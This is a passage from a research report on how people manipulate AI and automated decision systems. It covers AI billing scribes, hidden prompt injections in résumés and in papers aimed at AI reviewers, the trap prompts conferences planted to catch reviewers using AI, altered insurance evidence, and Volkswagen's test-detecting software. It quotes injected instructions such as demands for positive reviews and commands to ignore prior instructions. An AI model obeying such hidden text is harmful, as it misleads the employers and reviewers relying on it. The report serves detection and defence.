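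Much of the extra revenue probably came from those patients. Revenue per visit rose by only 0.04 units, which accounts for 0.4 of the 1.81 units for a doctor with ten visits a week and 1.0 for one with 25. Most of the remainder would be payment for additional care.

The share of claims that insurers refused did not change. This is reassuring for a hospital deciding whether to buy a scribe, but it is weak evidence that the coding was accurate, because an insurer usually checks a claim against the doctor's note, and a longer note makes a higher code easier to defend whether or not the visit was complex. Holmgren and colleagues leave open whether the extra billing reflects more care, more accurate coding or upcoding.

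*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, a larger study by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues published in *JAMA* in April 2026, found an even smaller effect. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received a scribe. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on notes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments and saw 0.49 more patients a week. Their visits brought in an estimated $167 more a month at Medicare rates (95% confidence interval, $87 to $248).

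An extra 0.49 visits a week is about 2.1 a month, so the gain is roughly $79 per added visit. That is in the range of what Medicare pays for an ordinary follow-up appointment, so there is little sign of heavier coding, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule it out. The two studies also overlap, so they are not two independent results. UCSF was one of the five sites and supplied 552 of the 1,809 adopters.

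In both studies, most or all of the doctors who used a scribe chose to do so. A doctor who signs up may already be planning to see more patients or improve her billing, in which case the comparison would overstate the scribe's effect. At UCSF, adopters and non-adopters had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes this less likely but does not rule out a plan that began at the same time as the scribe.

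### Why the estimates differ

The Peterson institute's October 2026 report describes a health system where revenue rose by $1,004 a month per clinician, six times the *JAMA* estimate, after it introduced a scribe. Among established patients, level 5 visits rose by 5% and level 4 visits by 7% (Pennic, 2026, *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste*).

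This number had already appeared before October in the institute's April report, which traces it to a January 2026 case study by KLAS Research, a firm that rates health software. The case study covers customers of Suki, which sells scribes and hosts the study on its website. Axios puts the gains in the study at "as much as" $1,000 a month, which suggests a figure near the top of the range.

| Estimate | Who it covers | Extra revenue per clinician per year |
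|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Five academic systems, with a comparison group | About $2,000 |
| Holmgren and colleagues | One academic system, with a comparison group | $3,044 |
| Suki case study, cited by the Peterson institute | One multihospital system | About $12,000 |
| Scribe vendor's claim, cited by Wennberg and colleagues | The vendor's customers | $13,000 |

The two higher figures come from vendors' marketing, and vendors have an incentive to publicise their most successful customers. If the case study only compared revenue before and after the scribe was introduced, its figure would also include growth that was already under way. The Peterson institute notes that the share of complex office visits has been growing for a decade.

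But the academic figures may be too low for other hospitals. Both use Medicare's prices, and commercial insurers generally pay more. The *JAMA* estimate covers only standard visit fees. It also averages over everyone given access to a scribe, including at least 780 clinicians who used it for fewer than half of their notes. Clinicians who used it more often added twice as many visits. UCSF did not raise productivity targets for adopters, but a hospital chain that bought a scribe to increase revenue might set higher targets and train its doctors to meet them.

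These estimates don't directly test the Blue Cross findings, because they cover outpatient visits and the Blue Cross studies cover hospital stays. Billing a visit one level higher adds tens of dollars, but a secondary diagnosis can add thousands to a hospital payment. Scribes in clinics could therefore have a modest effect on bills while coding tools in hospitals have a large one. The academic studies are good evidence against the largest claims about scribes, but they don't cover software that searches inpatient charts.

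AI accounts for a small part of the growth in health spending, even by the insurers' figures. *AI was supposed to cut health care costs* (Kim, 2026) describes a report in which the consultancy PwC forecasts that costs will rise by up to 9% in 2027. PwC ranks AI first among the new pressures but attributes more of the increase to old ones such as wages and supplies.

### Data that could separate accuracy from inflation

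Researchers would first need to know when each hospital started using each tool. The Peterson institute's workshop suggested requiring providers to disclose when AI has helped to produce a code. With those dates, researchers could check whether recorded anaemia jumps when a hospital starts using a tool but stays level at similar hospitals that don't have it yet. This would show how much of the growth the tools cause, but not whether the added diagnoses are correct.

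To find that out, independent doctors would have to review charts from before and after the change, without knowing which period each chart came from or what the hospital had billed. They would also have to review patients without the code. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 births a year and records anaemia in 40 mothers the year before it buys a tool and 123 the year after. If the reviewers find about 120 real cases in each year, the hospital had been missing at least 80, and the tool has largely corrected its records. If they find only 45 in each year, at least 78 of the new codes are wrong. The Blue Cross plan's audit examined only patients who had the code, so it could detect false codes but not cases the hospital used to miss.

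For anaemia, the reviewers could start with haemoglobin results, which the laboratory produces regardless of what the hospital later bills. They could also count iron prescriptions to catch milder cases that a count of transfusions would miss. A visit level is harder to verify because it depends partly on the doctor's reasoning. Dai and colleagues suggest comparing the audio of randomly chosen visits with the signed notes. That would expose notes that record an examination that never took place or a symptom nobody mentioned, although a doctor may weigh a serious risk without saying so.

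A hospital could also release the tool's logs, which would show how many diagnoses the software suggested adding and removing, how much each was worth, and how often doctors agreed.

The strongest design would give the tool to randomly chosen doctors or wards first. Rotenstein and colleagues cite two trials that randomly assigned scribes to measure time savings, so a similar trial could measure billing and accuracy. Comparison groups will become harder to find, however. In a survey cited by the Peterson institute, every large health system that responded had already adopted AI for clinical documentation. Hospitals that introduced their tools in stages could still let reviewers see their old charts and the date each department started using the tools.

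## Manipulated documents found in real submissions

Billing records can show that a hospital's coding changed, but they rarely show whether anyone meant to fool a model. Hidden text is more direct evidence. A writer or a piece of software put it in the file, and a researcher can find it by comparing the words a computer extracts with the words a person can see on the page. Job applicants and scientists have both left hidden text in their documents. Insurance claims and company reports seldom contain anything so easy to count, so the evidence about them is weaker or less direct.

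### Hidden text in 200,000 résumés

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report the largest count in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They searched 196,682 résumés held by hireEZ, a recruitment platform. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

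The researchers built two detectors. The first uses simple rules to flag text that a reader could hardly see, such as letters smaller than four points, letters almost the same colour as the background, or passages that leave next to no ink on the page. These rules flag only about 2% of résumés. OpenAI's GPT-5 then reads the flagged passages and decides whether each is an attempt to manipulate the screening or an accident, such as a fragment of a watermark. The second detector gives GPT-5 a picture of every page along with the text extracted from the file, and has it identify which extracted words are missing from the picture.

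Both detectors produced a result for 62,029 résumés in the newer set. The picture comparison often timed out on long documents, so about a quarter of the set dropped out. The researchers then checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Hidden manipulation confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Two-step detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Picture comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
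| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From these checks, they estimated that 86.1% of the résumés flagged by the two-step detector contained hidden manipulation, compared with 92.7% for the picture comparison. They used the two-step detector for the full count because it could process the whole collection for about $20, while the picture comparison would have cost $2,680. The two-step detector flagged 2,030 résumés in total, 1.19% of the newer set and 0.91% of the older one.

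### How firm the 1% is

Zhang and colleagues' own checks don't quite support their claim that their figure is a conservative lower bound. The two-step detector flagged 793 of the 62,029 résumés, and about 683 of those were real cases. The picture comparison found another 41 that the detector had missed, bringing the total to about 724. This is lower than the number flagged because the detector's false alarms outnumbered its known misses. The same correction would lower the overall rate from 1.03% to about 0.94%.

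Hidden text that both detectors missed could affect the estimate more. The researchers found none in 100 résumés that both detectors had passed, but a sample that small could easily contain no cases even if 2% or 3% of such résumés had hidden text. At 3%, the true rate would be about 4%. One percent is therefore a reasonable best estimate, though the true rate could be further above it than below it.

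Some descriptions exaggerate the trend. In the older set, the share of résumés with hidden manipulation stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell back to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. In the newer set, the share fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%. The researchers suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they did not test either explanation.

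Duke University's account of the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), instead reports that the numbers "rose sevenfold" between July 2024 and November 2025. Both descriptions can be true if Kingery means the number of manipulated résumés and the platform was handling about ten times as many résumés by the end of that period. In that case, employers would have far more manipulated résumés to deal with, even though the average applicant had become less likely to send one.

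### Keywords rather than commands

Applicants mostly hid lists of skills, certificates, descriptions of past work, or requirements copied from the job advertisement, rather than commands to the model. This kind of manipulation, called data injection, made up 90.5% of the cases in the newer set and 95.7% in the older one. Explicit commands appeared in roughly 140 of the 196,682 résumés. Some were as crude as "Hire Me", and about 60% combined several tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions and then praising the candidate. The researchers found none of the computer-optimised strings of odd characters that many academic attacks use.

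Job applicants were hiding keywords in résumés before language models existed. Those who did so in 2019 were presumably trying to fool software that searched for particular words, and many applicants may still be doing so. Counting all hidden keywords as prompt injection makes the study look more like a measure of attacks on language models than it is. The study is a better measure of how many applicants hide text from human readers to influence any kind of machine.

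Nobody checked whether the applicants had the skills listed in the hidden text, so some of it may be true. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, told Kingery that some applicants may have used a template without knowing it contained hidden text. The researchers also had no information on who got an interview, and they could not count lies in visible text, which are probably more common.

The prevalence of data injection affects which defence is worth buying. Zhang and colleagues tried three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden manipulation. PromptArmor found seven of the 100 and PromptGuard found five, because both look mainly for commands. DataSentinel found 87, but it also flagged nearly all the honest résumés. The comparison somewhat favours the researchers' own methods, since they chose the 100 from cases that both of their detectors had already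 caught. Still, a hidden line reading "Python, Java, SQL" looks normal once extracted, and can be recognised as manipulation only because it was hidden.

Manipulation rates were fairly similar across occupations. Technology workers accounted for the most cases because so many of them applied, but their rate was close to the average. People with doctorates had the lowest rate, about 0.6%, although that figure is based on only a dozen cases.

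### A staffing firm's 10%

ManpowerGroup, the largest staffing firm in the United States, finds hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. Its head of data analytics, Max Leaming, gave the figure to the New York Times in 2025, in an article that The Star reprinted as *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it*. The article also reports that Greenhouse, a hiring platform that handles about 300 million applications a year, estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick.

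Differences in what each organisation counts may explain a small part of the gap between 10% and 1%. ManpowerGroup's figure covers hidden text, which could include leftovers from templates and file conversion, while hireEZ's covers only passages that a language model judged to be manipulative. But only about 2% of the hireEZ résumés contained any text that broke the visibility rules, so including accidental hidden text would raise hireEZ's figure to about 2% at most.

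The rest could come from different applicants or looser rules about what counts as hidden. ManpowerGroup may also use AI mainly on the kinds of application where tricks are more common, or count the same résumé each time its owner applies. Its software may search more places, since applicants do not always hide text on the page. The Star mentions one who put more than 120 lines of code in the data of a headshot photo, where a detector that examines the text on the page would not look. Leaming's figure has no published method, so outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations apply. Because the hireEZ and Greenhouse figures agree, 1% is the safer figure for a general hiring platform, though an employer's rate could be well above it.

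Several applicants defended the practice. Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, argued that if agencies can use AI to read résumés, applicants can write their résumés for AI. He received five interview invitations within days of adding hidden praise, but at least one recruiter found it and rejected him. A recent graduate got one interview from about 60 applications with her ordinary résumé and six from about 30 with hidden prompts. The difference is unlikely to be pure luck, but she sent the second batch later, perhaps for different jobs. A reporter looking for people who used the trick is also more likely to hear from those it seemed to help.

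### Eighteen papers with instructions for AI reviewers

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported that 17 papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. Lin repeated the search in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2026) and found 18.

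Ten of the 18 papers contained instructions for the model to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline of the desired review, with four strengths to praise and a list of trivial weaknesses to mention. Seven papers used the same sentence, which suggests that authors copied it from one another.

Lin found the papers by typing known phrases into a search engine, so he would have missed any that used different wording. An author also has most reason to include the command in the conference submission, which is usually private, and can delete it before posting the paper publicly. Lin therefore treats 18 as a minimum, not an estimate of how common the practice is. He found no examples on four other preprint sites, including those for biology and medicine.

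Evidence from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) suggests that authors remove hidden prompts before their papers are published. The organisers found "a handful" of hidden prompts in papers accepted for the 2025 conference, according to ICML's *Publication Ethics*. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, later scanned the published versions of 3,257 accepted papers with a tool that compares a file's text with what character-recognition software can read on the page. It raised three alarms, all false. The tool may have missed some prompts, but it had found the hidden prompts in all 113 real documents that Murray had collected from the web. That test was easier, because he had found many of those documents by searching for phrases like the ones his tool looks for.

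Some hidden commands in Murray's collection also had nothing to do with personal gain. Most of the 113 documents were résumés or preprints with hidden requests for a favourable verdict, but one résumé contained a command to write a story about Shrek.

### The authors' defences and the conferences' response

One co-author, an associate professor at KAIST in South Korea, told Nikkei Asia that the hidden prompt was inappropriate and that the team would withdraw the paper from ICML. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Many conferences forbid reviewers from using AI, so on this view the prompt affects only reviewers who break the rules.

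The complaint about reviewers has some basis. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that reviewers used AI for at least 15.8% of the reviews at the ICLR conference in 2024. If those reviews had been spread at random, a paper with four reviews would have had about an even chance of getting at least one. But the wording of the prompts doesn't fit the defence that they were traps. Lin points out that a real trap would make the AI write something that exposes the reviewer without helping the author. Murray found a preprint that did this by telling any AI reviewer to include the phrase "methodically considered", but none of Lin's 18 did.

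Lin calls the hidden prompts a "questionable research practice" rather than misconduct, partly because some authors may have copied them without much thought. ICML called them scientific misconduct even where reviewers aren't allowed to use AI, comparing them to a bribe offered to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. It let the 2025 papers stand because the conference was about a week away, but reported the authors to its board. For 2026, ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* made prompt injection grounds for rejecting every paper by the same author, even if some co-authors didn't know about it.

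ICML then used the technique itself. The organisers hid an instruction in every submitted paper, telling any language model to include in its review two phrases chosen at random from a list of 170,000 (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by people who had agreed not to use AI, and rejected 497 papers connected with those reviewers. Although these numbers count misconduct by reviewers rather than authors, they are the best field evidence that a hidden instruction in a submitted paper can affect a real review. However, the instruction asked only for harmless phrases, and a model might be more likely to refuse an order to praise the paper.

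The organisers of NeurIPS, another large AI conference, set a similar trap in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer found one of these prompts, assumed the authors had written it, and at first rejected the paper. He reversed the rejection when he found a prompt in a second paper. Anyone counting hidden prompts in conference papers now has to separate those added by authors from those added by organisers.

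The conferences have published much less about authors. ICLR (2026) reports rejecting 779 submissions for breaking rules and describes its checks for invented references and AI-written reviews, but gives no number for hidden prompts.

Authors can't use the excuse about lazy reviewers when a conference uses AI openly, because they know that a model will read the paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AAAI conference gave an official AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. AAAI kept all the human reviewers and had the AI give no score, which limited what an author could gain from manipulating the AI review. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and committee members who answered a survey agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation.

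### Faked evidence in insurance claims

A claimant's altered photograph usually has no hidden layer to search for, and insurers publish little about how many they find. The British insurer Aviva detected a record £233 million of claims fraud in 2025, according to Insurance Business' *Aviva detects record £233 million in fraud*. That total covers all claims fraud, not only faked photographs and documents. It also includes Direct Line, which Aviva bought in July 2025, but many of the more detailed figures in Aviva (2026) exclude Direct Line.

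Aviva reported only "a growing number" of claims with AI-generated images and manipulated documents, mainly in motor insurance. Insurance Times' *We work tirelessly to root out fraud and stop it* repeats the phrase without a count. Some fraudsters invented accident scenes or damage. Much of the other fraud did not require AI. Insurance Business describes home-insurance customers who exaggerated their losses in otherwise genuine claims, and loss assessors who inflated repair costs.

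The OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that fraudsters' use of AI tools led to more than £230 million in fraudulent claims. Aviva's figures do not support attributing that amount to AI.

Other British disclosures have the same limitation. The ABI, the insurers' trade association, counted 98,400 fraud-related claims worth £1.16 billion in 2024, 12% more claims than the year before. *Allianz turns to AI to tackle huge spike in insurance fraud* (Garlick, 2025) reports that Allianz UK found £92.6 million of fraud in the first half of 2025, up 34% on a year earlier. Both totals cover every kind of fraud and leave out forgeries that insurers failed to detect. Because they measure only detected fraud, a rise could mean more fraud, better detection or both.

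Verisk, which sells fraud-detection tools to insurers, surveyed 1,000 American consumers for its *State of Insurance Fraud Study*. In the survey, 55% of Generation Z consumers, but only 12% of baby boomers, said they were at least somewhat likely to bend the rules by slightly altering a photo or document that supported a claim. This is some evidence that younger people see less wrong in editing, but it can't be turned into a rate of fraud, because Verisk asked what people were willing to do rather than what they had done, and a slight alteration could mean cropping a picture.

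An insurer could get a much better figure by investigating a random sample of the claims it has already paid. Investigators might inspect the car or ask the garage for its own copy of the invoice. If they found altered evidence in 12 of 1,000 claims, the resulting estimate would include forgeries the insurer's software had missed.

### Annual reports written for machine readers

Companies can change the wording of reports that investors scrutinise without hiding or falsifying anything. Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang studied this in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, a 2020 working paper that the *Review of Financial Studies* published in 2023. American listed companies file their reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which logs downloads from its website. The researchers counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded reports from a great many companies in one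 day. They used these downloads to estimate how much each company could expect software to read its next report.

Companies that expected more machine readers produced files that were easier for software to process, but this is weak evidence on its own, because such companies may also be larger or better organised. A stronger test uses a change in how software measured tone. Programs had often counted negative words with a general Harvard dictionary, which classes everyday accounting words such as "liability" as negative. In 2011, the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and many investors adopted it in their programs.

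After 2011, companies with many machine readers cut back on words from the new list, relative to words that the Harvard dictionary counted as negative, a pattern they had not shown before. If these companies had simply wanted to sound more cheerful, they would have cut both kinds of word, and there would be no reason for the change to start when the new list came out. The effect was stronger at companies that needed outside finance and weaker at those with more to fear from lawsuits, which is consistent with managers weighing the benefit of a better score against the risk of misleading shareholders.

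The study could not distinguish companies that described the same bad news in milder words from companies that left some of it out. Investors might object only to the omissions. Its method finds a tendency across thousands of reports but cannot identify any one report as manipulated. The 2023 version adds a similar test around the 2018 release of BERT, a Google language model that reads words in context, and again finds that companies with more machine readers adjusted their tone. That supports the original result but is not an independent replication, because it comes from the same researchers.

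## Court cases and regulators' findings

Court documents sometimes record who changed what and why, unlike billing data or word counts. Their reliability depends on whether and how the case ended. A company that pleads guilty admits the facts in its plea. One that settles a civil case usually pays without admitting anything, and a new lawsuit gives only the accuser's account. Most of the best-documented cases involve automated systems simpler than AI, such as an alert on a doctor's screen, an emissions test or a payment formula.

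### A paid alert on the doctor's screen

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, made software that doctors used to keep patients' records. The software also showed clinical decision support alerts, which suggested what to do next when a record met certain criteria. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company admitted soliciting nearly $1 million from a major opioid company to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020) notes that the settlement identifies the opioid company only as "Pharma Co. X".

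The insider in this case was the tool's supplier, Practice Fusion, which misled the doctors who relied on it. The company controlled the software, earned the fee, and had promoted the alert to the opioid company as a good return on investment. To expose the scheme, a reviewer would have had to compare the alert's advice with independent medical guidelines or find out who had paid for it. Testing the software for faults would not have worked, because the alert appeared exactly when its designers intended.

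The admissions are better evidence of the payment's purpose than of its effect. Between 2014 and 2019, doctors wrote many prescriptions after seeing alerts that drug companies had helped design, but they might have written some of those prescriptions anyway.

Other parts of the government's case, including thirteen more deals over alerts, remained allegations, which Practice Fusion settled. Drug companies allegedly chose the guidelines behind some alerts, set the criteria that triggered them and in some cases drafted the wording. Practice Fusion was also subject to audit, because its software needed certification under a federal programme. It allegedly told the certifying body that doctors could export a standard set of patient summaries, although several versions could not do this. Doctors who relied on the certificate then made false statements when they claimed federal incentive payments.

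Prosecutors charged the company with two felonies in January 2020 but agreed to defer the prosecution if it met certain conditions. It paid about $26 million in criminal penalties and $118.6 million to settle the civil claims. It also had to publish documents about its conduct and get an independent organisation's approval for any sponsored alert before doctors saw it. This was the first criminal case against a supplier of medical-records software. The government's announcement does not explain how investigators discovered the payment.

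### A car that recognised its test

In 2006, Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market. Its managers realised that the engine could not meet strict new limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful exhaust gases, and still attract enough buyers. The company admits in the statement of facts attached to its plea agreement with the Department of Justice that its engineers instead wrote software to cheat the official test.

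Regulators ran that test on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car run in place, and they published the pattern of speeds they used. When the software detected the pattern, it ran the emissions controls in a mode that met the limit. On ordinary roads it reduced the controls, and NOx emissions sometimes reached 35 times the limit. Some engineers objected in late 2006, but a supervisor decided to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught.

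Volkswagen's software sometimes classified ordinary driving as a test. In 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They reprogrammed the cars to start in road mode and added a check for steering-wheel movement, because drivers don't turn the wheel during a test on rollers. The company installed the change in older cars during maintenance and told customers and regulators that it was an improvement.

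Volkswagen profited from the cheating because it could not legally have sold the cars without certificates showing that they met the limit. In its larger engines, the software also used less of the urea solution that removes NOx from the exhaust, so the cars could have a smaller urea tank, a bigger boot and longer gaps between services.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by putting portable analysers in three diesel cars and driving them along motorways, through cities and over hills in California (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). Two of the cars were Volkswagens. Depending on the route, one emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and the other 5 to 20 times. In the official laboratory test, both had emitted about half the limit or less.

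The researchers could discount some innocent explanations. None of the cars indicated a fault, and the road tests began with warm engines, which normally emit less NOx than cold ones. The third car stayed within the limit on most routes, so ordinary driving did not always produce such high readings. But that car exceeded the limit about tenfold on the hilly route, so a high reading on the road did not prove cheating. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars.

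Regulators needed another year and a half to learn the cause. The California Air Resources Board ran its own tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions, but the company blamed driving patterns and technical problems. Regulators then threatened to withhold approval of the 2016 models. On August 19, 2015, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed supervisors and told the board that the cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer and on the road. The company admitted to the cheating software two weeks later. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credits the university's researchers with raising the first questions.

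Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in March 2017, and the court accepted a $2.8 billion penalty, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. The scheme covered about 590,000 cars. The department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* also lists $1.5 billion in civil penalties, two earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion in total, and charges, then unproven, against six executives and employees. One of the civil agreements required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had been used to detect the cheating.

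The software only had to recognise a pattern that regulators had published, so it did not need AI. Carmakers have to know the emissions limit to design a legal car, but the software would have had much more trouble recognising a few unannounced drives on ordinary roads. The road test also measured the exhaust directly, so the researchers did not have to know that the software existed.

### Insurers and unsupported diagnoses

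The US government pursues most false medical bills under the False Claims Act, which applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money. The Act allows private individuals, often employees, to sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. Several recent cases concern private Medicare plans, which can raise their risk-adjusted payments by submitting a false diagnosis or failing to withdraw one.

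In March 2026, the insurer Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million to settle two sets of allegations. The Department of Justice's *Aetna Agrees to Pay $117.7 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* describes a chart-review programme in which Aetna paid coders to list every condition that patients' medical records supported. Aetna allegedly asked Medicare for more money when the coders found a condition it had not reported. It also allegedly left diagnoses it had already reported in place, and kept the payments, when the coders found no support for them.

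These allegations concerned payments for 2015 and involved human coders, and the government did not mention AI. Software could do the same search more cheaply, but the alleged dishonesty was in what Aetna did with the results.

The other allegations concerned diagnoses of morbid obesity between 2018 and 2023. Aetna allegedly submitted or failed to withdraw these diagnoses for people whose recorded body mass index (weight relative to height) was inconsistent with them. A simple program could have compared each diagnosis with the recorded index. A former Aetna coding auditor brought the case and will receive just over $2 million. Arnold & Porter's *Aetna Pays $117.7 Million as Government Intensifies Medicare Advantage Scrutiny* (2026) explains that Aetna signed two settlement agreements. No court found Aetna liable.

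Two months earlier, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, which runs both health plans and medical practices, had agreed to pay $556 million. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Settle Medicare Risk Adjustment Fraud Case* calls this the largest False Claims Act settlement over risk adjustment in private Medicare plans. It was more than three times the $172 million the insurer Cigna paid in 2023.

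The government alleged that from 2009 to 2018 Kaiser searched patients' histories for diagnoses it had not yet submitted, then urged doctors to add them to the notes of past visits. Doctors often did so months after the visit, and sometimes more than a year after. According to the Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, many of the added diagnoses had nothing to do with the visit. Kaiser allegedly set targets for doctors and clinics, tied bonuses to those targets, and ignored warnings from its own doctors and compliance auditors.

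The announcement refers to "various mechanisms" for mining patients' histories, which could mean software, human reviewers or both. Either way, a doctor had to agree to change the note. Hospitals now use the same sequence of search, suggestion and approval with AI coding tools. The approval is a weak safeguard if the doctor's bonus depends on giving it. Kaiser settled without any determination of liability, so these remain allegations too.

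Massachusetts sued UnitedHealthcare in May 2026 over a plan for older people on Medicaid. The state pays the plan according to three levels of need, which depend on an assessment in the member's home. *AG Campbell Sues United Healthcare for Defrauding MassHealth Out of $100 Million* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company reported depression or anxiety in members who had no such diagnosis or treatment, placed others in the highest level although they didn't qualify, and claimed that members needed daily skilled nursing when most did not. The state says that the company learned of many of the wrong classifications from internal reviews in 2018 and 2019 but never repaid the money.

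The state alleges that the company's nurses were pressured to describe members as sicker than they were, and it does not mention AI in its announcement. UnitedHealthcare calls the complaint "meritless", as Bloomberg Government's *Massachusetts Sues UnitedHealthcare Alleging Medicaid Fraud* reports, and argues that the state is wrong about what care these members should receive. Because the dispute is partly about medical judgement, it is harder to settle from documents than a case in which a patient's body mass index contradicts a diagnosis.

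### Records written with AI

Prosecutors have begun to charge people with using generative AI to produce false evidence. In June 2025, CMS (2025) announced charges in Illinois against five people over a $703 million Medicare scheme. The defendants allegedly used AI to create fake recordings of patients agreeing to receive products. According to the charges, the patients' details came from theft and deceptive marketing, so at least some of the defendants look more like outsiders than insiders.

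Two men from Pennsylvania fit the definition of an insider better, because they had enrolled as providers in a Minnesota Medicaid programme that helps people find and keep housing. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Fraud Tourists Plead Guilty to Minneapolis Medicaid Fraud* describes how they travelled repeatedly from Philadelphia to Minneapolis and called themselves "The Housing Guys" at homeless shelters. They signed people up and billed for help they never gave. According to the IRS's *Fraud tourists plead guilty to Minneapolis Medicaid fraud*, they took about $3.5 million for some 230 clients, or roughly $15,000 per client.

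When insurers asked for proof, the men invented emails about their clients and used ChatGPT to write client notes. The IRS's *Six additional defendants charged, one defendant pleads guilty in ongoing fraud schemes* adds that one of them signed notes with the names of nonexistent employees, while the other generally kept no notes until an insurer asked for them. Both pleaded guilty to wire fraud in February 2026. FOX 9's *'Fraud tourists' plead guilty to Minnesota Medicaid scheme* reports that the state had suspended payments to them in summer 2025 and referred the case to law enforcement, and that the sentence in one man's plea deal is 3.5 to 4.5 years.

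Four more men pleaded guilty in July 2026 to taking about $2.2 million from the same programme. They too used AI to create records when insurers questioned them. The Department of Justice's *Four Men Plead Guilty to $2M Minnesota Medicaid Fraud* calls this part of a "burgeoning trend". That may be right, but two cases from one programme in one state are weak evidence of a trend.

In both Minnesota cases, AI helped to conceal a fraud that did not depend on it. The Pennsylvania men's scheme began in February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT, and consisted mainly of billing for services that were never provided. O'Lear, the owner of the X-ray company, had also forged records to get through an audit, without a chatbot. But a chatbot can write hundreds of plausible notes in an afternoon, which weakens any audit that relies only on providers' own paperwork. The insurers could have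 learned more by phoning some of the 230 clients.

None of these defendants is known to have altered an image with adversarial noise or hidden a command in a claim. The forged notes were meant to satisfy an insurer's request for documents, and they would have served that purpose whether a person or a model read them.

### Why cases can't be counted as frauds

Case totals, like insurers' totals of detected fraud, are a poor guide to how much fraud takes place. In 2025, the annual US crackdown on healthcare fraud led to charges against 324 defendants over $14.6 billion in alleged false claims. In 2026, there were 455 defendants and just over $6.5 billion in alleged false claims, according to the Department of Justice's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 455 Defendants Charged* (2026). The number of defendants rose by 40% in a year while the value of the alleged false claims fell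 by more than half.

A single case can account for much of the difference. One scheme counted in the 2025 total still had $4.41 billion in escrow when CMS announced the charges. The totals also depend on how many investigators the government employs and where it sends them. Minnesota's housing programme has led to several prosecutions partly because federal and state investigators are working together on fraud there.

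The frauds that reach court are also not representative of fraud in general. When an insider invents a client, someone can testify that nobody came, but prosecutors have no false statement to quote when an insider chooses the best-paid combination of true diagnoses. Large schemes attract more attention than small ones, and many cases depend on an employee who knows the rules and is willing to report an employer. Volkswagen sold cars with the cheating software for about five years before anyone outside the company published road measurements that raised suspicion.

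The lack of a major case over an AI scribe or coding tool is weak evidence that nobody has misused one, because such cases take years. Ronda Osinek, who had trained Kaiser's doctors in coding, filed her lawsuit in August 2013, according to KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement*. Kaiser settled more than 12 years later. At that pace, a lawsuit filed over an AI scribe at the end of 2026 would end in 2039.

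## Designing a deployment that expects strategic users

Employees and prosecutors often expose a fraud years after the money has gone. An organisation that plans to let a model approve payments can avoid some of that loss by working out before launch how users might profit from the model's errors. This takes little mathematics, but it requires people who know the daily work, such as a billing clerk and a practising doctor, because a software team may not know which words on a form users could easily interpret in their own favour.

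### A threat assessment before launch

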